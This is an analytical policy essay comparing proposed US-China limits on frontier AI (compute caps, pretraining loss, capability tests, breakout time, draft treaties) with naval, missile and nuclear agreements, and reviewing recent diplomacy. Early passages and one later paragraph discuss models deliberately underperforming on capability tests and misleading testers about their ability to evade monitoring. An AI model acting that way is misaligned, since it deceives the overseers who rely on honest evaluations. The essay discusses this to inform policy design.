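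A failed test is also poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The model may fail because the testers gave it too little time, the wrong tools or bad instructions. Companies' safety policies already rely on tests to show that a model's risk stays below some limit, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that few remaining tests are hard enough for this. One of its suggestions is to use unsolved research problems. These would stay difficult for longer, but if a model failed to solve one, it would be hard to know how close it had come.

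Developers subject to a limit would have reason to want a low score, and they could get one by testing a model with weak tools or a small budget for reasoning. Kaplan thinks this would be harder than inflating the loss, because a company would have to make its product worse or deliberately lie, and an auditor could catch the lie. His argument is convincing for models on sale, since anyone can buy access and repeat the test. It is weaker for models a company keeps for its own research, which have no customers and may matter most.

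The model itself might also underperform on purpose. A system that recognised a capability test could answer some questions wrongly to avoid the restrictions a high score would bring. Testers could respond by training the model further on the test tasks, to draw out abilities it was not showing. Measuring loss on the base model should reduce the danger, because a base model only predicts text and has not yet been trained by reinforcement learning to pursue goals. Pachocki's measure is better than Kaplan's in this respect.

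### Tons, launchers and enriched uranium

Every AI measure has a rough counterpart among the earlier treaties.

| Measure | When the parties can know it | Link to the feared capability | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement | When designers plan the ship, though outsiders cannot check it exactly | Loosened as ship design improved | More fighting power per ton |
| Missile launchers | While builders dig the silos | Loosened sharply with multiple warheads | More warheads per launcher |
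| Uranium enrichment | At any time, if inspectors have access | Fixed by physics | Larger stockpiles and more centrifuges |
| Training compute | Before training | Loosens about sixfold a year | More efficient methods |
| Pretraining loss | Before reinforcement learning | Scores can differ by 22 points at nearly the same loss | More reinforcement learning, or a deliberately worse loss |
| Capability tests | After training | Close at first, until models outgrow the tests | Deliberate underperformance |

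A cap on training compute most resembles a cap on warship displacement, since both limit what goes into a design and leave designers free to get more out of it. Compute is easier to define than displacement, but its connection to capability weakens much faster. A 35,000-ton battleship built in 1936 was better than one built in 1922, but it was not equal to a ship of several million tons. If AI training efficiency improves sixfold a year, one year of progress has the same effect as six times the compute.

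Limiting AI models by their loss would have the same weakness as limiting missiles by counting launchers. Reinforcement learning can make a base model much more capable without changing its loss, just as multiple warheads made each launcher more dangerous without changing the count. Loss is also harder to verify, because countries could count launchers by satellite, but outsiders cannot measure the loss of a model they don't have.

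Capability tests would have to meet the standard set by measurements of uranium enrichment. An inspector can measure a sample of uranium and calculate how much work separates it from bomb material, and that calculation will be as valid in fifty years as it was in 2015. Nobody can calculate how much work separates a capability score of 180 from one of 190, or say what a model at 190 could do. During the dispute over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, scientists could eventually calibrate their instruments with explosions of known size, but no AI model has an independently known capability that could be used to calibrate capability tests.

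The measures in the table also become available at different times. A regulator can compare planned compute with a cap before training starts, and a developer can watch the loss during pretraining and stop. A capability score is available only once the company has the model, so a rule based on scores alone could restrict what the company does with a forbidden model but could not prevent the company from creating it.

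### Combining the measures

These weaknesses differ enough that combining the measures is attractive. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki's common limits also allow for other measurements, so the two disagree mostly about how much to rely on loss.

Suppose a combined rule barred any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 140. Of the OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5 would fail on loss, o1 and o3 would fail on capability score, and only GPT-4o would pass. A company could no longer get around the loss limit by doing more reinforcement learning. But the rule would bar GPT-4.5 even though its capability score of 137 is below the ceiling. The Iran agreement also needed several limits at once.

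Combining measures of capability helps less when they all fail for the same reason. A company that hides a model also hides its compute, loss and test scores. A model that can tell it is being tested might mislead testers about both its general ability and its ability to evade monitoring.

AI's contribution to AI research is probably the hardest measure to write into a rule. METR studied this at Anthropic with unusually good access, and reportedly found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who had seen that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Such an estimate could inform a decision, but it is a poor basis for accusing a rival of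 breaking a treaty.

Nobody has yet settled the details needed to turn these proposals into a limit that companies or governments could keep. They would need to agree on the numbers, a secret test text, someone trustworthy to hold it, and a margin for error like the one or two slight breaches a year that the nuclear test limit tolerated. They would also have to decide what happens when one measure shows a breach and another does not. Testers will need to replace the tests as models outgrow them, and each replacement could unintentionally move the limit. The condition for lifting a limit is equally vague, because progress in understanding and monitoring AI is at least as hard to measure as capability.

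Some current proposals avoid having to measure capability by using waiting periods instead. In November Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Amodei has also suggested that companies wait a set number of days after training a new model before using it for AI research. Auditors could check a waiting period from dated records, much as anyone could check compliance with the fourteen-day rule on embryo research by counting days. Waiting periods slow the growth of capability but do not set a level at which it has to stop.

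## Monitoring, rivalry and the reward for breaking an AI limit

A limit on AI would last only if each party could see that the others were keeping it and expected to lose by breaking it. The earlier cases suggest four things to check: what outsiders can see, how the limit affects each party's position against its rivals, what a party could gain by cheating, and how many others could build the same technology. AI compares fairly well with the precedents on the first and badly on the last two.

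### What outsiders can see

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. They draw a lot of power, need cooling and fast connections, and come from a supply chain with few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. An intelligence agency should be able to find a large data centre about as easily as it once found missile silos.

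Finding out what the chips are used for is harder. Daley places AI computing somewhere between ballistic missiles and biotechnology in how hard it is to monitor. A missile silo has one purpose, and satellites can photograph it. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and an inspector has to go inside to tell which. A data centre is as conspicuous as a silo, but its chips can be used for commercial products, intelligence work or a forbidden training run.

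American export controls have already run into this problem, because outsiders could know where chips were without knowing who was using them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes how Chinese AI developers rented American computing power in data centres outside China, through a loophole that the US Commerce Department moved to close only in November 2026. The department also restricted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying such computing power to Chinese customers.

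Algorithmic research is even harder to monitor, because satellites cannot detect a better training method. Monitoring large clusters will still slow this research if researchers need large experiments to show that a new method works. But if a small group can find a much more efficient method on modest hardware, a limit on large clusters could fail even if inspectors find every one.

### What closer inspection costs

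Governments could reduce these doubts by giving inspectors more access, but that brings back the trade-off between assurance and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. In Daley's example, the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of compute. To check the declarations, a monitor might ask for an inventory of a country's chips and for details of how they are connected, how heavily they are used, and what passes over the network. The monitor could then work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work.

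Daley thinks AI makes this trade-off worse over time. Better analytic systems can find more breaches in a given set of records, but they can also extract more secrets, even from records handed over years earlier. A government that fears this will hand over less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then cite that uncertainty and demand more access, which revives the original fear. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

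His main precedent is the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers came from political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not from seismologists. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

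Daley's partial remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected country can check what the system collects, keeps and passes on. For example, chips might use cryptography to prove how much training they had done without revealing the method. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works against a hostile state.

The feedback loop is a forecast, since no AI agreement has tested it. The quarrel over Soviet test yields developed in much the same way, with officials using real uncertainty to resist a stricter limit. That quarrel ended, however, and the two governments later accepted far more intrusive inspections of their missiles. Daley's argument shows why negotiators may be slow to agree on monitoring, which is a serious problem when the technology changes every few months.

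### Who would be in second place

A freeze at today's levels would keep the United States ahead. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on slowing AI that leaves it permanently in second place, much as Japan came to reject its 60% ratio.

Chinese state media coverage supports this reading. After the American debate about slowing down began, Qi (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts thought both sides aimed to contain China. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster had already warned that AI safety talks could serve that purpose (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Such statements may partly be a bargaining position, but a government that lets its media say this for months will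 find it harder to sign an unequal treaty.

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States be ready to throttle China's AI development and use that threat to secure a deal in which both countries slow down. The most obvious way to do this is to restrict China's supply of chips. In the repeated game, the threat makes an open race worth less to China and so makes mutual restraint more attractive. President Harding planned to use a similar threat against the other naval powers in 1921.

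The threat will work only while China needs American chips. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement of American controls would raise the 2027 ratio of American to Chinese computing power from 6 to 12. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China makes. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China has ordered few of the best American chips it can still buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own supply, though he thought China was still many years behind.

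The threat could also succeed in producing an agreement that later fails. Japan signed in 1922 partly because it feared a race it could not win, and many of its naval officers spent the next decade trying to undo the agreement. A deal that China accepted under pressure could leave the same grievance.

A capability hold could set one ceiling for everybody and let those behind catch up to it, instead of fixing the ranking. The nuclear test limit, for example, was 150 kilotons for both superpowers. The United States would still have more chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts its advantage in computing power at about nine to one, so it could run roughly nine times as many copies of the best permitted model. The Washington treaty had the same structure, with one maximum gun calibre for all and unequal tonnage. China might find a common ceiling easier to accept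 than a freeze in second place, but the American advantage in chips might prompt its planners to ask for a limit on numbers as well.

### Whether a short lead could become permanent

A navy that cheated on the 1922 naval limits could gain some armour or speed. The developer of a more capable AI might use it to build the next one, and repeat this with less and less human help. Rhodium calls the end point, where models build their successors without people, "full" recursive self-improvement, and says it is not yet possible but may be near. People disagree about whether the first developer to get there would win a decisive lead or the effects would spread gradually.

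If AI progress accelerates, a lead can become more dangerous even if it stays the same length in time. Suppose one country is three months ahead and the pace of progress doubles every six months. After two years the pace is 16 times what it was, so a three-month lead equals about four years of progress at the original speed. During those three months, the rival may face systems it can't understand or resist.

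Even so, the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the rival from catching up, for instance by disabling the rival's data centres. If the leader can do that, faster detection will not deter cheating once the advantage is won, as in the repeated game. Otherwise, the rival reaches the same level a few months later and the cheat gains much less.

A lead might not last. Extra computing power speeds up research less than proportionally, because some experiments have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese competitor might do research only 1.9 times as fast. He adds that China could erase much of the American lead by stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or by training its own systems on American models' answers. Poor security therefore reduces the reward for racing ahead,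 and improving it, despite the obvious benefits, would make a secret lead more valuable.

Nobody yet knows which view is right, and that uncertainty may help an agreement. Daley thinks limited monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would become a lasting one.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

Some supporters of a pause want to set the limit by breakout time, the measure used in the Iran agreement. Regulators would estimate how long a well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted models to dangerous ones, rather than ask which models are dangerous in themselves. One version aims for two to three years. Estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that an estimated three years might turn out to be one, which is about how long governments might need to notice a breach and respond.

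Unlike a simple ceiling, the idea takes into account that a permitted AI model can do research on its successor. Enriched uranium, by contrast, helps a plant enrich more uranium only by providing a better starting material. Suppose six equal steps separate today's models from the forbidden level. The first step takes six months, and each later step takes 20% less time than the one before because better models speed up the work. All six steps take about 22 months. If the parties allow models to rise three steps before stopping, the remaining three take only seven and a half months, about a third of the total.

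Regulators could lengthen breakout time by lowering the permitted level or by limiting chips, and Parrack's estimate gives a rough idea of the exchange rate. If 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast, and the same relationship holds elsewhere, speed rises as compute to the power *a*, where

3.5^*a* = 1.9, so *a* = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

Speed then grows roughly with the square root of the number of chips. Halving Iran's centrifuges doubled its breakout time, but halving a developer's chips would lengthen its breakout time by only about 40%. To bring breakout time from seven and a half months back to two years, a treaty would have to cut the chips available to a cheat to about a tenth, so stopping early is much easier than stopping late and compensating with fewer chips.

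A breakout rule could require developers to give up models they already have, if the forbidden level is less than two years away. The Washington treaty also required scrapping, but navies sank their ships or broke them up where others could see, while a company can delete a model's weights and still keep a copy on a few storage drives. The rule also depends on knowing where the danger begins and how fast research would get there. For uranium, physics determines the danger point and the centrifuges determine the speed, but for AI both have to be forecast.

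### Companies, published models and civilian value

Five governments owned the leading navies and could give them orders. Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, so governments would have to carry out an agreement through domestic law. Daley lists laboratories, cloud providers, chip makers, export officials and intelligence agencies among those who would help carry it out, each with its own secrets and interests. But only a few companies can train frontier models today, most of them in two countries, and that is few enough for serious negotiation.

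The larger difficulty is that many more can follow close behind. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models, run them and train them further. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of these open-weight models, from China, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap is wider for models that companies have not released. Unlike a battleship, though, a published model can be copied by thousands of people, and no treaty can recall it after that.

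A hold would therefore have to set the limit for published models well below the ceiling. Outsiders would also start from the best published model. If that model were only a few months' work from the ceiling, the breakout time for any group with enough chips would be a few months, whatever the American and Chinese governments had agreed.

AI differs from most of the precedents even more sharply in its civilian value. A better AI model can earn its developer a great deal, and investors have already put in money expecting better ones, whereas battleships earned nothing and the governments of 1922 saved money by not building more. Supporters of a hold can answer that, unlike a ban, it leaves existing products on sale, so companies would lose only the extra income from stronger models. Commercial value also gives governments a way to penalize violations. Daley suggests suspending a violator's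 access to the other side's market, which would have had little effect on a navy.

Companies may also benefit from moving more slowly. Parrack notes that accidents, pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If careful development avoids such setbacks, a slower pace sets a company back less than it appears to. This argument supports a modest slowdown better than a complete stop, which would delay a company far longer than any accident has so far.

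### A draft treaty against large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most complete attempt to write these lessons into law. It includes a full draft agreement and a commentary relating it to existing treaties. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. The agreement would stop dangerous advances in AI and preserve access to current systems, which amounts to a capability hold that could last decades.

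The draft sorts new training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and they consider it much worse to set the limit too high than too low. The parties could change the thresholds later.

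They would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost five years to reach the prohibited one. But the prohibited threshold is low enough that a cheat who linked 20 such clusters could reach it in three months, with about $10 million in chips. The cheat would gain little at first, since many existing models were trained with more compute, but the gain would grow if training methods kept improving.

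For that reason the draft also prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or undermine the monitoring. This goes further than the ABM Treaty, which did not restrict research. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. The recombinant DNA halt shows that scientists can pause research, but they did so voluntarily and expected to resume within months.

Other parts of the agreement have closer precedents. Tracking chips from the factory to the data centre resembles how inspectors tracked Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers could build reliable monitoring into the hardware. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that other countries could join, and each of the two could use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. Keeping the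 council small should make the limits easier to amend. The Washington powers amended their rules less often than ship designers found ways around them.

Scher and colleagues want every country to join the agreement because those outside it could catch up. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Members would therefore offer outsiders access to AI infrastructure, apply export controls and sanctions to those that refused to join, and disrupt dangerous projects if necessary. The estimates date from late 2025, but a halt by the United States alone, or with only China, would still gain little time.

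They acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk exposing secrets, hurt industry and markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They thought it would be sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that advances in AI could weaken it. A year has passed without a treaty. The draft's requirement that the United States give up its lead may be necessary to win China's consent, but it is also the provision most likely to make Washington reject the treaty.

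### Plan A and open research

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation rather than a forecast, takes a different approach to hidden research. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Capability keeps rising slowly for much of that period, so Plan A is more a managed slowdown than a hold at one level.

Under the plan, AI progress comes mostly from adding computing power, while the agreement holds back improvements in algorithms. This helps with monitoring, because governments can count chips but not ideas. The plan also requires research on algorithms to be fully public, so that each government can see what the other's laboratories have found and outside experts can check companies' safety claims. Academic publication provided a similar check on biologists in the 1970s.

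In the debate about openness that followed the plan's announcement, one critic warned that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that publishing it would make it available to everyone. He wanted security clearances for researchers, criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge, and Chinese and American officials working inside each other's laboratories. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though he was open to stricter rules if governments were willing and could limit the harm.

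Another participant objected that under the secret version, once officials in both capitals knew of a very efficient algorithm, each government could run it covertly without the other detecting it. Openness does not solve this problem. Both versions also depend on large experiments remaining necessary, and the participants disagreed about how likely that is. One supporter of the plan gave a rough personal estimate that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would make a breakthrough on a few chips unlikely.

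Plan A also differs from the MIRI draft in how long it expects cooperation to last. According to one reader's summary, the plan assumes that the treaty will eventually collapse and the arms race will resume. The slowdown helps only to the extent that safety research gets ahead of general AI research in the meantime. The assumption is sensible, since most of the closest precedents ended.

The weakness of this design is that capability might jump if the treaty collapsed. After ten years of building data centres, both countries would have far more computing power than they have now, and the limits on algorithms would be gone. A supporter of the project proposed limiting chips tightly instead, which would also slow the improvement of algorithms, and thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. With less hardware available, a breakout would be slower, but more of the remaining progress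 would be in algorithms, where inspectors can't see it.

### The case against an agreement

Sceptics draw on two warnings from earlier treaties. The R Street Institute cites the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, and the National Institute for Public Policy warns that America observes its treaties more scrupulously than its adversaries do. With AI, the difference in compliance could be large, because American companies have employees who leak, and journalists and legislators watch them closely. The same agreement could therefore constrain American companies more than Chinese ones. Even if both sides complied, Americans might stop preparing for China to leave, a danger that both institutes see in the Washington treaty.

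Others add that the delay would put the United States at a disadvantage. According to Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would mean losing the edge over China. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) is more sympathetic to slowing AI but thinks a pause would be a blunder if the country later had to resume from a worse position.

The comparison with biological weapons is weaker than it first appears. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet programme did not need anything as large as a frontier data centre. A secret Chinese training run at the frontier would need tens of thousands of chips, which other governments are already trying to count. But the comparison gets stronger as algorithms improve, because a given capability then needs fewer chips. The sceptics' case is therefore more convincing against a permanent limit than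 against one lasting a few years.

Parrack answers the argument about delay. He thinks the important American advantage is in computing power, which China would need years to match, and not the lead of a few months in research. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China spends half of its unit on research and the United States matches that, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI, 17 times China's 0.5. It could slow its research to a safer speed, stay level with China, and use the remaining compute for its economy, army and security. He assumes that slowing down is right on safety grounds and asks only whether the United States can do so without falling behind China.

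His answer depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. Rhodium, which counts all the compute available to Chinese firms, puts the American advantage at about six or seven to one in 2027. It expects the ratio to fall to between three and five to one by 2030 if President Trump takes a more transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power. A hold might need stricter export controls to reassure Washington, but those controls would persuade Beijing that the aim is containment. This conflict is a more serious objection to a hold than the claim that China would cheat.

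China also has reason for suspicion, because the United States left both the ABM Treaty and the Iran agreement while the other side was complying. A Chinese sceptic could reverse the National Institute's argument and say that America keeps the letter of its agreements until a new president finds them inconvenient. An AI treaty would have to work despite both kinds of doubt.

### What governments have agreed

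No government has accepted a ceiling on AI capability. The White House's voluntary accord of September 2026 does not include one, and Leicht wrote two months later that nobody in Washington or San Francisco knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. Voters may be more willing than politicians to slow AI. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly, though they were not asked what they would give up to slow it.

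American policy towards China has been less consistent than Trump's public statements suggest. In September he was rejecting AI guardrails while his officials held a first round of talks with China about them, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

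According to their official statements, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides will use the dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The statements use different names for the technology, since Trump prefers "super intelligence". The arrangement is close to what Thorbecke recommended before the summit, which was that the talks should aim to show each side what the other fears and should stay separate from the trade dispute. It is much less than Daley's advance warning of training runs, which is itself less than a limit.

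Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement restricts how armed forces may use AI but not how capable developers may make it. It would also be very hard to verify, because outsiders can't see whether a person or an AI made a decision.

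The dispute over chips continued throughout. The Commerce Department tightened its controls days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two sides remained divided over AI chips and export controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Wider agreements have been no stricter. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no common limit on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure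 of risks and independent checks, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027.
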